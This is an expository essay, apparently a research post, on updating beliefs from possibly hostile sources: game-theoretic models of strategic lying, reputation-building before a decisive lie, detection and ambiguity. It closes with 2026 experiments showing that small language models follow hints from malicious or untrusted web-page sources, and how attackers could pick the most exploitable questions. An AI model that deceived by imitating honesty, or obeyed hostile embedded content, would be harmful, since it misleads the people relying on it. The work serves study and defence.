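An adversary that controls every message can do no better than to make them all uninformative. A limited adversary does damage by exploiting the trust that honest messages have built, and each lie may reduce that trust. It therefore has to imitate honest sources much of the time and choose carefully when to lie.

The commenter who gave the Tamperer result in *Circular belief updating* said that a Tamperer with limited options might have a "pretty complicated" best strategy. The sorcerers in the thread have simple best strategies. Bright, who wants attention, orders the deck, while Dark, who wants to stay hidden, leaves it shuffled.

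Another commenter suggested that Dark should make the cards look random by breaking up runs and obvious patterns. That might fool a careless observer, but it would reveal his interference to a careful one. Only about 4.5% of shuffled decks have no neighbouring cards of the same rank. If Dark always separated such pairs, a deck without any would be about 22 times as probable with Dark as without him. The first commenter believed there was a proof that, against a perfect reasoner, Dark's only equilibrium strategies are those that leave every order of the deck equally likely.

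### Using a secret gives it away

In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied what happens when someone can profit from a secret only by acting on it in view of an opponent. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl, 2021) describes one of their examples. A fair coin decides whether the state is 1 or 2, and only the adversary sees the result. In every round, the adversary plays "top" or "bottom" while the agent plays "left" or "right". The adversary scores 1 for top and left in state 1, or for bottom and right in state 2, and nothing otherwise. The agent sees the adversary's moves but not the scores, and wants to keep the adversary's total low.

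Suppose the adversary uses its knowledge of the state by playing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. In the first round the agent can only guess the state, so the adversary scores 1/2 on average. But the adversary's first move reveals the state, so from then on the agent plays right in state 1 and left in state 2, and the adversary scores nothing.

If the adversary instead chooses its move by tossing a coin, it scores 1/4 per round whatever the agent does, and the agent never learns anything. After three rounds, the adversary has scored more by hiding the secret than it would have by using it.

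When both players know which round is the last, the adversary can hide its secret until then. Over ten rounds this earns 9/4 + 1/2 = 2.75, compared with 2.5 for hiding it throughout. (With four or more rounds it can do slightly better still by favouring the profitable move a little early on.)

Hiding the secret is also less useful if it soon goes out of date. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) studies the same kind of game with a state that can change between rounds. If a new coin toss decides the state each round, the informed player can always use what he knows and win half of the rounds.

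### When to reveal part of the truth

Let p be the agent's probability for state 1, and u(p) the most the adversary can guarantee per round at that belief without using its secret. In the example, the adversary's best move is to play top with probability 1 − p, which gives

u(p) = p(1 − p).

This is also the expected Brier loss of an agent that states p. Aumann and Maschler proved that over a long game the adversary's average score is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is never below u. The graph of this function looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u. The prosecutor who got 60% of defendants convicted used the same construction.

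The adversary can reach points on the string by revealing just enough to shift the agent's belief to one of the places where the string touches the graph. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) explains why it can't do better. The agent's belief can rise or fall, but its expected future value always equals its present value. A probability that moves this way must eventually settle. Once it does, the adversary is no longer revealing anything and scores only u at that belief. So the adversary can do all its revealing in the first round.

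In Aumann and Maschler's first example, u is already concave, so the adversary should reveal nothing. If the adversary instead loses 1 wherever it gained 1, it should reveal everything. It then loses nothing by playing bottom in state 1 and top in state 2, whereas it would lose 1/4 per round by hiding the state.

Pahl gives a game in which the adversary's best strategy is to reveal part of the truth. The agent can bet on either of two states or choose a third option. If the agent bets, the adversary scores 4 when the bet is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the agent chooses the third option, the adversary scores 2 when its move matches the state (top for state 1, bottom for state 2) and loses 2 when it doesn't.

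At even odds, an adversary that reveals nothing scores 0, because the agent takes the third option. An adversary that reveals everything also scores 0, because the agent bets correctly. But suppose the adversary's first move is top with probability 1/4 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2. After seeing top, the agent gives state 1 a probability of 1/4, and after seeing bottom, 3/4. In the first case, the agent now loses 1 on average by betting on state 2. It also loses 1 on average with the third option, because the adversary will play bottom from then on, which matches the state with probability 3/4. The adversary therefore scores an average of 1 in every later round by giving the agent a hint that is right 75% of the time.

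When an adversary faces several agents, a hint to one of them can lower its score against another. Suppose it plays this game and the first example at once, with the same state in both, against two agents who can each watch both games. Its hint in one game also shifts beliefs to 1/4 or 3/4 in the other, where its score falls from 1/4 to 3/16. Pahl shows that the adversary can avoid this loss in some equilibria, but these require all the players to follow a fixed pattern of moves that reveals nothing, with punishments for anyone who departs from it.

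*On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) notes that Aumann and Maschler's model is the special case in which the state never changes. When the state can change without the agent seeing it, the agent's belief drifts back towards the long-run average, so a single revelation at the start is no longer enough. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the adversary should alternate between periods of hiding and revealing to keep the agent away from beliefs at which the adversary would score badly.

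### A good record can be part of the deception

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the source in the running example is captured. It answers many minor questions, which the agent can check afterwards, and then one that matters. If a captured source answers the minor questions exactly as an honest one would, any record of those answers is as likely from one as from the other. So after a thousand minor questions, the probability of capture is still 10%, and the source's reports still can't move the odds by more than a factor of 9.

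A captured source that imitates an honest one well also makes mistakes. An honest source rarely gets ten answers in a row right, so if the agent knew that captured sources told the truth about every minor question, ten correct answers would raise the probability that the source is captured from 10% to 51%.

An agent that expects a captured source to be right only half the time will treat 16 correct answers out of 20 as 47 to 1 evidence that the source is honest. So just by behaving normally for 20 answers, the adversary can lower the agent's probability that the source is captured to about 0.2%. The agent will then let the source's later reports move its odds by up to 425 to 1.

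Perfect imitation isn't quite an equilibrium, though. If the agent expected perfect imitation, it would ignore the source's record, and the adversary could then lie about the minor questions without damaging its reputation. So the adversary should lie about them slightly more often than an honest source makes mistakes.

A game with only two questions shows how much more often. The adversary knows both answers, and the agent learns the first answer before it hears the second report. The adversary wants to maximise the agent's total Brier loss, with extra weight on the second question. A captured source always lies about that question, since it has no reputation left to protect. On the first question, the equilibrium depends on how much more the second one matters:

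| Weight of the second question | How often a captured source is wrong on the first | Probability of capture after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| 2 times | 68% | 4% | 28% |
| 10 times | 29% | 8.9% | 14% |
| 100 times | 21% | 9.9% | 10.4% |

An honest source would be wrong 20% of the time. A correct first answer is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a captured source had reason to lie. If the two questions matter equally, the adversary has no reason to wait, so it lies on the first question, and a correct answer proves that the source is honest. If the second question matters a hundred times as much, the adversary has a strong reason to wait, and the agent learns almost nothing about the source from the first answer.

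### Faking under suspicion

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) analyses a longer version of this problem. An investor funds a startup that may or may not be viable, and watches a noisy stream of performance reports, which matter to the investor only as evidence. A viable startup performs well on average, but one that isn't viable can secretly pay to produce the same average performance. The investor wants to stop funding a startup that isn't viable, while the startup wants the money for as long as possible.

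In equilibrium, the investor stops when its probability that the startup isn't viable rises above a cutoff. A startup that cares little about the future never fakes. A more patient one fakes only while the investor is moderately suspicious, because it has little to gain when its reputation is good and gives up when its reputation is very bad. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a nonviable startup fakes when the investor's probability is between about 0.20 and 0.63. It fakes most at the cutoff of 0.57, where a small change in the investor's belief matters most.

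If the investor can act quickly, the model predicts that expected performance rises as the investor's suspicion approaches the cutoff, because bad startups fake so much more. Ekmekci and colleagues note that Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork all reported rapid growth not long before they collapsed. This pattern is consistent with the model, though three famous failures aren't a test of it.

More accurate reports don't always help the investor. Suppose the reports contain very little noise and the investor can withdraw its money quickly. A bad startup that didn't fake would soon lose its funding, so it fakes almost all the time, and the investor is no better off than with no reports. The investor would do better with moderately noisy reports, because the startup would have less reason to fake. If the investor can withdraw only after a long delay, the startup also fakes much less or not at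 all, and very accurate reports then soon reveal whether it is viable.

As both sides become very patient, the investor again learns nothing useful. Its belief may still move, but never far enough to change the decision. The investor would like to promise not to use what it learns against the startup, which would make faking pointless, but the startup has no reason to believe such a promise.

### When lies leave traces

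An adversary may also risk having individual lies caught. Suppose it has captured the source completely. Without detection, it would lie half the time, and the agent's loss would be 0.25. Now suppose each lie has probability d of leaving a trace that the agent notices, while true reports never leave one. When the agent notices a trace, it knows the opposite answer is correct, so its loss is zero.

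Let r be the agent's trust in a report with no trace. In equilibrium, lying and telling the truth must do the same expected damage, so

(1 − d)r² = (1 − r)².

If the agent catches half of all lies, r is 0.59 and the expected loss falls to 0.17. If it catches 90%, r is 0.76 and the loss is about 0.06.

The adversary lies more often as detection improves. It lies 59% of the time when the agent catches half its lies, and 76% when the agent catches 90%. Better detection makes reports that pass the check more believable, so a true report helps the agent more and an undetected lie hurts it more. An agent that catches many lies therefore can't conclude that its detector is failing to deter them.

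The agent always gains from better detection here because the game is zero-sum. In other games, better detection may help the deceiver. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) studies a network whose defender sets up honeypots, decoy computers meant to attract attackers. The defender can describe any machine as real or as a decoy. Without detection, the attacker ignores these descriptions and decides whether to attack based only on the proportion of decoys. In one numerical example, the defender's expected payoff jumps when that proportion rises from 40% to 41%, because the attacker gives up.

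Pawlick and Zhu then let the attacker detect false descriptions some of the time. In some cases, the game no longer has an equilibrium in which both sides act predictably, so at least one has to randomise. They also find that the defender can sometimes do better against an attacker who has learned to detect deception.

The prosecutor example shows how this can happen. When he could say whatever he liked, the judge ignored him and convicted nobody. Suppose she catches four-sevenths of his lies, and he faces no penalty for them. He still calls all 100 defendants guilty, and she catches him lying about 40 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the remaining 60 are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict all 60. Her ability to catch lies has therefore raised the number of convictions from 0 to 60. With a perfect detector she would convict only the 30 who are guilty, so the prosecutor prefers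 a judge who catches some of his lies to one who catches none or all of them.

### Can anyone compute these strategies?

*Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) shows how to find both players' worst-case strategies in short games with one informed player. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The state can change in response to the informed player's moves, and the paper applies the method to detecting intruders in a computer network.

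Long games are hard to solve because the informed player's linear program has separate variables for every possible sequence of the player's past moves. If the player has two moves to choose from each round, there are over a million such sequences after 20 rounds.

The players don't need to remember all this. The informed player needs to track only the current round, the current state and the belief that an opponent who knew its strategy would form from its past moves. The uninformed player can't compute that belief because it doesn't know the adversary's strategy. Li and colleagues show that it can instead track a list of numbers they call the regret, one for each possible state. Each number is based on the most the player might still lose if that state were true. To update the list, the player needs only its own strategy and the moves it has seen the adversary make. The uninformed player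 can therefore play its worst-case strategy without working out a posterior.

When both sides have secrets, neither can track beliefs this way, because the beliefs now depend on both players' strategies. Orpa and Li (2020), in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, give each player a substitute it can calculate alone. The linear programs still grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so Orpa and Li divide long games into short windows and solve each one separately. This isn't optimal, but they prove a limit on how much worse it can be than optimal play in the worst case. They test the method on an underwater sensor network that an opponent is trying to jam.

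In more general games, both players may be unsure of the state and unable to see some of each other's moves. *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) works backwards from the last round, using the information both players share. This method gives the game's value if an equilibrium exists, and otherwise only bounds on what each side can guarantee. When one player knows everything, including what the other knows, an equilibrium always exists and the method also gives that player's strategy.

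Limits on the adversary can make its best strategy harder to compute. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025) study an attacker that crosses a grid using a simplified map, which merges some squares into regions. The attacker must choose its moves with the same probabilities in every square of a region. A defender who doesn't know which map the attacker has watches its path for a while, then places a barrier where it expects the map to cause the attacker the most trouble. Linear programming would be enough if the attacker could choose different probabilities in each square, but requiring them to match puts products of unknowns into the equations, which makes the problem much harder.

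In the simulations, the attacker randomises its path to hide which map it is using, and does significantly better than if it took the path that would be best with no defender watching. It hides its map only when that improves its own result, so the defender isn't always left as uncertain as possible.

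## What if the agent does not know what the adversary can do?

The agent can still limit its losses, but only by assuming something about the adversary, and it loses its protection if the assumption is wrong. So far the agent has usually known the tampering rate, or the chance that a source is captured. In practice it often has to guess these numbers.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose the agent in the running example assumes a tampering rate of 10% and so believes each report at 0.72. If the real rate is ε and the adversary always lies when it can, the agent's expected Brier loss is

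0.5184 − 0.352(1 − ε).

This rises above 0.25, the loss from ignoring the report, once the real rate passes about 24%. At 60% the loss is about 0.38. The table gives the losses for several guesses:

| Real tampering rate | Assumes 0%, believes 0.8 | Assumes 10%, believes 0.72 | Assumes 30%, believes 0.56 | Ignores the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.160 | 0.166 | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.227 | 0.25 |
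| 30% | 0.304 | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.448 | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.640 | 0.518 | 0.314 | 0.25 |

Believing a report is better than ignoring it if the report's real accuracy is more than halfway from 0.5 to the agent's trust in it. If the agent's trust is 0.72, the halfway point is 0.61.

An agent loses little by being slightly too suspicious. If it allows for 10% tampering when there is none, its loss is only 0.006 higher than necessary. Allowing for 30% adds much more to its loss if the source is honest, and still doesn't fully protect it if the real rate is 60%.

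### Why preparing for the worst means learning nothing

An agent with no idea of the tampering rate could use the worst-case rule. But because the source might be captured, the agent would then have to ignore every report and stay at 0.5, even if it thinks capture is very unlikely.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) proves a general version of this. The agent has a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. Ignoring the message is an optimal worst-case strategy if, for every prior in the set, the agent can't rule out that the message is unrelated to the answer.

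The agent could assume that every message is at least slightly informative, which in the running example means a tampering rate below 37.5%. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) avoids that assumption by having the agent minimise regret instead. Regret is the extra loss the agent suffers compared with an "Oracle" who sees the same data and also knows how good the data are. Under the Brier rule, an agent that states p when the Oracle would state q has a regret of (p − q)².

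An adversary that wants to maximise regret can't just destroy the data. If the data are worthless, the Oracle also stays at the prior, so an agent that ignores them has zero regret, whereas ignoring perfect data produces a regret of 0.25.

Suppose the agent starts from even odds, receives a single yes-or-no report, and knows only that the report's accuracy is between 1/2 and 1. Whatever probability it gives to the report being correct, its regret is greatest when the accuracy is either 1/2 or 1. A probability of 3/4 makes the regret equal in those two cases, which minimizes the maximum regret. The agent should therefore give "yes" a probability of 3/4 after a report of "yes" and 1/4 after a report of "no". Its regret is then at most 0.0625, while trusting the report fully or ignoring it can each lead to a regret of 0.25. In equilibrium, the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether the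 report will be perfect or useless, and 3/4 is the Bayesian posterior against that strategy.

The answer depends on the scoring rule and the range of possible accuracies. The same calculation with the logarithmic rule gives 0.8, because that rule penalizes an agent more for being unsure when the Oracle is certain. If the agent knows that the source is right at most 80% of the time, the Brier rule gives 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8.

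### What happens with more data

With two reports, the adversary still chooses between perfect and useless data, but makes the data useless about 59% of the time. The agent should then assign a probability of only 0.79 to what two agreeing reports say, and its greatest regret falls to 0.043. With three or more reports, the adversary mixes useless data with data of some intermediate accuracy. If it mixed in perfect data instead, any disagreement between reports would prove the data useless, which would help the agent too much.

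As the number of reports n grows, this accuracy approaches

1/2 + 0.8/√n,

and the adversary chooses it about 48% of the time. With 100 reports it is 58%, and with 10,000 it is 50.8%.

The square root comes from the size of random fluctuations in the number of "yes" reports. If a useless source sends 100 reports, about 50 will be "yes", give or take 5. If a source is right 58% of the time, about 58 will be "yes" when the answer is "yes" and about 42 when it is "no". A count of 58 could easily come from either source, so the agent doesn't know how much weight to give it. If accuracy approached 1/2 more slowly than 1/√n, the agent would learn the answer. If it approached 1/2 faster, neither the agent nor the Oracle would learn anything, and regret would vanish. Che and colleagues prove that the adversary must use the 1/√n rate for any finite set of signals and any strictly proper scoring rule.

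Regret therefore never falls to zero in the worst case. With the limiting values above, it stays at about 0.033 no matter how many reports there are, only slightly below the regret with two reports.

This worst case requires an adversary that degrades the data further whenever the agent collects more. If the source has some fixed accuracy above 1/2, the agent eventually learns the answer, but more slowly than the Oracle. After n reports, the Oracle's expected loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−an), while the agent's shrinks like e^(−b√n), where a and b are constants. Collecting four times as many reports quadruples the Oracle's exponent but only doubles the agent's.

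In small samples, the cautious agent can be too credulous. It gives a single report a 0.75 probability of being true, even if the source is right only 60% of the time. In large samples, it is almost always too skeptical. Suppose 80 out of 100 reports say "yes" and the source is right 80% of the time. The Oracle's odds for "yes" are 4⁶⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁶ to 1. The agent's odds are about 4,000 to 1 (using the limiting values), because it allows for a source that is barely better than chance.

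### What the regret result leaves out

Che and colleagues assume that a report is never more likely to be wrong than right. Their adversary can degrade the data, or forge messages up to the blinding threshold, but it can't make the source systematically misleading, so the model doesn't cover a captured source that always lies.

The result depends heavily on what the agent assumes about the source's accuracy. If the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, then for every source the agent might face, there is an equally possible one with its "yes" and "no" reports swapped. The rule that minimises regret has to treat the two sources alike, so an agent that starts at even odds stays at 0.5 however many reports it receives, which again amounts to ignoring them all.

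The result is stranger if accuracy can be anything from 0 to 0.8, as in the running example when the tampering rate is completely unknown. Under the rule, the agent then gives a single report a probability of 0.4, and so leans slightly towards the opposite answer. This is because the Oracle gains so much from knowing that a source always lies that the agent would regret not having disbelieved it. If the source is honest after all, the agent loses 0.32 and would have done better to ignore the report. In this respect, regret is a poor guide for an agent that mainly wants to avoid being fooled.

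In the model, the adversary fixes a single accuracy for all the reports in advance, so the model also does not cover an adversary that builds up a good record on minor questions and then lies about an important one.

### Two bookies

In Che and colleagues' model, the agent commits to a rule before it sees any data. They point out that if the adversary could instead choose the data's quality separately for each set of results, more data wouldn't lower the agent's worst-case regret. Grünwald and Halpern had already found that timing also explains a puzzle about agents that keep a set of distributions.

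In their example, an agent knows that the answer is "yes" with probability 2/3. It will see a message and then guess the answer, losing 1 if it is wrong, but it has no idea how the message is related to the answer. Before seeing the message, the best worst-case plan is to guess "yes" whatever the message is, for an expected loss of 1/3. But if the agent waits for the message and then conditions every distribution it considers possible on that message, some distributions make "yes" certain and others make it impossible. The best worst-case choice is then to toss a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. This happens whichever message arrives, so the agent can predict that it will abandon its plan, which is known as time inconsistency.

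Grünwald and Halpern explain this as a game between the agent and a bookie who picks the true distribution from the set. If the bookie picks before the message arrives, he can make "yes" less likely after one message only by making it more likely after the other, because the two probabilities must average to 2/3. The agent should then follow the original plan. If the bookie picks after seeing the message, he can make "yes" unlikely whichever message it was, so the agent should toss the coin. In this second game, seeing the message can leave the agent worse off, because the bookie has seen it too and may benefit more from it.

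An adversary that only writes messages is like the first bookie, because the answer is already settled when the message arrives. The second bookie is a better model of an opponent who can still change the outcome, such as a company that publishes a forecast and then decides what to do.

### When an observation widens every estimate

Grünwald and Halpern also describe an example by the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before seeing the first toss, the agent gives heads on the second a probability of exactly 1/2. After seeing it, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first toss was heads or tails. This widening is called dilation. A report from a complete stranger has the same effect on an agent that conditions every distribution in its set, and the effect was milder for the contestant who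 didn't know Monty Hall's habits.

The agent can sometimes do better by conditioning on less than it saw. For example, if an adversary forges both "definitely yes" and "probably yes", the agent should treat them as the same message. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a rule for updating sets of probabilities is guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match real frequencies, only if it conditions on some group of messages that includes the one received. In the Monty Hall problem, no such rule gives the best worst-case decisions, so an agent may have to choose between calibration and protection against the worst case.

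### Discarding implausible distributions

Conditioning every distribution in the set also has the drawback that evidence never counts against any of them unless it is impossible under that distribution. The opposite policy is to keep only the distributions that made the observation most likely. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise. After observing an event A, the agent keeps a distribution π only if

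π(A) ≥ ρ × the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave to A,

and then applies Bayes' rule to those it has kept. The threshold ρ is between 0, which keeps everything, and 1, which keeps only the best.

In Kovach's example, an investor called Kate consults three experts about the economy and then learns that it isn't growing. The experts had given this outcome probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. With a threshold of 1, Kate would listen only to the third expert, although the second did nearly as well. With a threshold of 1/2, she would drop only the first.

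In the running example, suppose the agent thinks a source might be right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. It checks ten answers and finds eight correct. An accuracy of 80% makes this record about seven times as likely as an accuracy of 50% does, and about 4,000 times as likely as an accuracy of 20% does. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent drops only the 20% possibility, so its trust in the next report, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, now ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

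Kovach shows that a threshold can make the order of the evidence matter. Suppose the first five answers are correct and only one of the next five is. An agent that applies its threshold after the first five drops the 50% source and can't bring it back. But the full set of ten answers is more than twice as likely from the 50% source as from the 80% source, and an agent that waited for all ten would have kept both. An adversary that controls the order can therefore gain by putting its correct answers first.

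The threshold also can't rule out the most dangerous possibility, a captured source that behaves honestly whenever the agent can check. Such a source's record looks the same as an honest one's. Kovach's theory describes how an agent with a given threshold behaves, but the agent has to choose the threshold.

### Putting a probability on distrust

A Bayesian agent can avoid using sets of distributions by assigning a probability to each possibility. If it thinks tampering rates of 0% and 60% are equally likely, it can treat a single report as having the average rate of 30% and give it a 0.56 probability of being true. Its expected loss is then 0.246, slightly lower than if it ignored the report, but rises to 0.275 if the rate is 60%.

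Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study an agent of this type. It has a description σ of how a source produces messages, but trusts it only to a degree τ, and updates as if the messages came from the mixture

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ,

where ρ is its idea of what happens if the description is wrong. One consequence is that surprising messages make the agent suspicious. In their example, a text message asks for money. A family member sends such a message with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 otherwise. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so an agent with complete trust would react in the same way to both. Now suppose the agent gives a 1% chance to a scammer who always asks for money. The ratio for the family member hardly changes, at 1.97, but for the acquaintance it falls to 1.01.

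Noor and Yang show that people who seem to violate Bayes' rule may be applying it correctly while doubting the source. But the agent still has to choose τ and ρ, and choosing badly leads to the losses in the table above.

### An honest speaker that no program can fully believe

Even an agent that is certain a speaker never lies may be unable to update correctly. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, considers a listener who hears an endless series of statements and updates on the fact that the speaker chose to make them, as the standard treatment of filtered evidence requires. He makes three assumptions about the listener:

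- The listener gives some probability to every way of speaking that a program could produce, meaning that for any list of statements a program can generate, the speaker might be working through that list.
- The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so the probability of X given that the speaker claims X is 1.
- The listener's beliefs are minimally consistent, so the probabilities of X and of its negation add up to at most 1.

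Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, in the order a simple program finds them. The listener gave this possibility a nonzero probability at the start. Each new statement rules out rival possibilities, so after finitely many statements the listener is more than 50% confident that the speaker will recite every theorem. Because the listener believes the speaker is honest, it must already give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those it hasn't heard yet. By the third assumption, it must give every statement that the theory refutes a probability below 50%.

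If the listener were a computer program, we could use it to separate theorems from refutable statements by checking whether it gives each one a probability above or below 1/2. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if arithmetic is consistent. So no computable listener can satisfy all three assumptions, even though this speaker is simple enough for the listener to predict its next statement.

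The argument doesn't require perfect honesty. If the listener believes each claim with probability 0.8, as in the running example, it must give every theorem a probability above 1/2 once it is more than 62.5% confident about what the speaker is doing.

One reply is that the problem comes from the idea of honesty, because it covers everything the speaker will ever say. A program could handle a weaker assumption, such as that everything the speaker says in the next thousand steps is true. It could also learn to remember the answers it has heard and, separately, to predict the speaker, without being able to work out everything that follows from the two together. Demski accepts that this may be the best a program can do, but finds it unsatisfying that the listener can't even consider that a speaker might be perfectly honest.

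Another reply is that the result has little to do with filtering, because the difficulty comes from expecting the listener to know now what follows from an endless computation. Demski largely concedes this and says the result would be better presented as one about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. He still considers it a problem for the Bayesian account, in which a hypothesis implies all its consequences immediately.

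The argument doesn't apply to an agent with one yes-or-no question and ten reports, because there are only finitely many possibilities to consider. A later post, *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, claims that rational updating is intractable, and sometimes impossible to compute, in the practical case of the two camps of rival news sources. The post gives no proof, and one commenter asked for the claim to be stated mathematically. Another pointed out that approximate updating is feasible when no belief in the network is too close to 0 or 1. The author replied that the hard part is working out when the evidence should make a reader switch from one camp's view of the world to the other's.

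Asher and Hunter, in *Interpretive Blindness and the Impossibility of Learning from Testimony*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. They model readers who can't check the facts and whose existing beliefs affect how they interpret what they read, which in turn strengthens those beliefs. They argue that even readers who also update their views about how to interpret sources will fail to learn from some bodies of testimony.

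## How do language models weigh evidence from sources that may be hostile?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models often shift their answers towards what a source says, even when the prompt describes the source as malicious or always wrong. A model that reads web pages, documents and tool results written by strangers is in the same position as the agent in the earlier sections. Researchers can estimate the likelihood ratio a model applies to a source's message by asking the same question many times, with and without the message, and comparing the answers.

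### A dog's opinion

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave four-choice exam questions to three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. Some versions of each question included a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The researchers chose the suggested option without regard to whether it was right. They ran each version 200 to 500 times and counted how often the model picked the suggested option.

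On average, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. A professor's opinion multiplied them by 47 and 31. (These ratios, and the others from this study, are average shifts in log-odds converted back to odds.)

In some respects the models behaved like Bayesians. A source shifted the log-odds by about the same amount on average whether the model started at 10% or at 90%, and it hardly changed the relative odds of the other three options. Bayes' rule predicts both results for a source of fixed reliability. It also predicts the same shift for every question, but the actual shifts varied widely. The dog and a friend tended to be persuasive on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

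### When the model knows how accurate the source is

To find out what a hint should be worth, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. An "independent predictor" was right with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. If X is the right answer, this predictor names X with probability r. If another option is right, it names X with probability (1 − r)/3, because X is then one of three wrong options. So if the model gave X a probability of p beforehand,

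odds of X afterwards = p/(1 − p) × 3r/(1 − r).

The log-odds should therefore shift by log(3r/(1 − r)), whatever p was. For a predictor that is right 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12, compared with 4 in the running example. The ratio is higher because, if X is wrong, a predictor that errs would name X only a third of the time. At 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, the ratio is 1 and the model should ignore the prediction. Below 25%, the model should lower its probability for X.

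| Stated accuracy | Ratio under Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 100% | infinite | 8.2 | 82 |

Both models moved towards X at every stated accuracy. When the prompt said that the predictor was never right, Gemma still chose its option in 73% of runs and Qwen in 79%, compared with 49% when there was no prediction. Gemma responded to every predictor roughly as if it were right 60% to 73% of the time. Qwen responded as if the range were 71% to 96%, so it was about right for a predictor with 95% accuracy and far too trusting of a poor one. (With 200 runs per question, the researchers couldn't have measured a ratio of 0 or infinity, so the first and last rows understate how far a model can move.)

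How often a model gives an answer can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer. A model that always picked the most probable option would choose it in every run even if it assigned that option a probability of only 60%, so a small change in probability could cause a large change in its answers. But this can't explain the results below 25%. Evidence against an option should make a model choose it less often, as long as the model tends to pick options to which it assigns higher probabilities.

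The models can respond to evidence against an option. When a professor thought the answer was *not* X, Qwen's odds for X fell by a factor of 22 and Gemma's by a factor of 4.5. They seem to make mistakes when they have to infer that a bad source saying "X" is a reason to doubt X.

### Malicious sources and warnings

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The hint still raised the odds of the suggested option by a factor of about 1.6 in both models. This increase was much smaller than when the hint came from a predictor that was never right, so describing the source as malicious reduced the hint's influence more than describing it as always wrong.

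The size of this error depends on the actor's strategy. If the actor always names a wrong option, the ratio should be 0. If its messages are uninformative, like those of the captured source, the ratio should be 1. The prompt is also slightly ambiguous because it gives what the actor *thinks* the answer is, and a well-informed liar's private opinion would be good evidence.

The effect varies widely around the average from question to question, and an attacker could exploit this. Using 425 questions where the suggested option was wrong, the researchers ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen responded to the friend's hint and selected roughly the top fifth. On these, the malicious hint made Qwen choose the wrong option 19 percentage points more often, compared with 6 points on randomly chosen questions. Someone with access to a model can therefore use harmless-looking tests to find the questions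 on which it is easiest to mislead.

In another test, the hint appeared inside what looked like an excerpt from an external web page, and nearly all the suggested answers were wrong. This presentation alone raised the dog's ratio in Gemma from 7 to 24. The researchers then added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer:

| | Ratio without the warning | Ratio with the warning |
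|---|---|---|
| Gemma, professor | 37 | 7.8 |
| Gemma, dog | 24 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, professor | 39 | 5.6 |
| Qwen, dog | 7.5 | 2.7 |

The warning helped a great deal, but a model that followed it would have had a ratio of about 1.

One possible cause is training that rewards a model for agreeing with people. Guo and colleagues trained a very small model to respond correctly to two sources, one informative and one worthless. They then rewarded it for choosing whatever either source suggested, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With their settings, the best response to this reward multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 5.3, whichever source suggests it. After this training the model followed the worthless source too, though still less than the informative one. They couldn't inspect how Qwen and Gemma were trained, so this shows only that such training could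 produce the effect. They tested only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, because larger ones would have been too expensive to run so many times.

### How much the model's own opinion counts

A good update also depends on what the agent already believed. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this in more than ten million trials, using twelve models with up to 70 billion parameters and eight kinds of problem, from arithmetic to genetics. They first measured how probable a model found each candidate answer, then showed it one candidate as the output of a tool or the claim of a user. They describe the result with a formula that in odds form is

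final odds = (initial odds)^w × strength of the evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, the weight w on a model's initial opinion is 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave their initial opinion too little weight.

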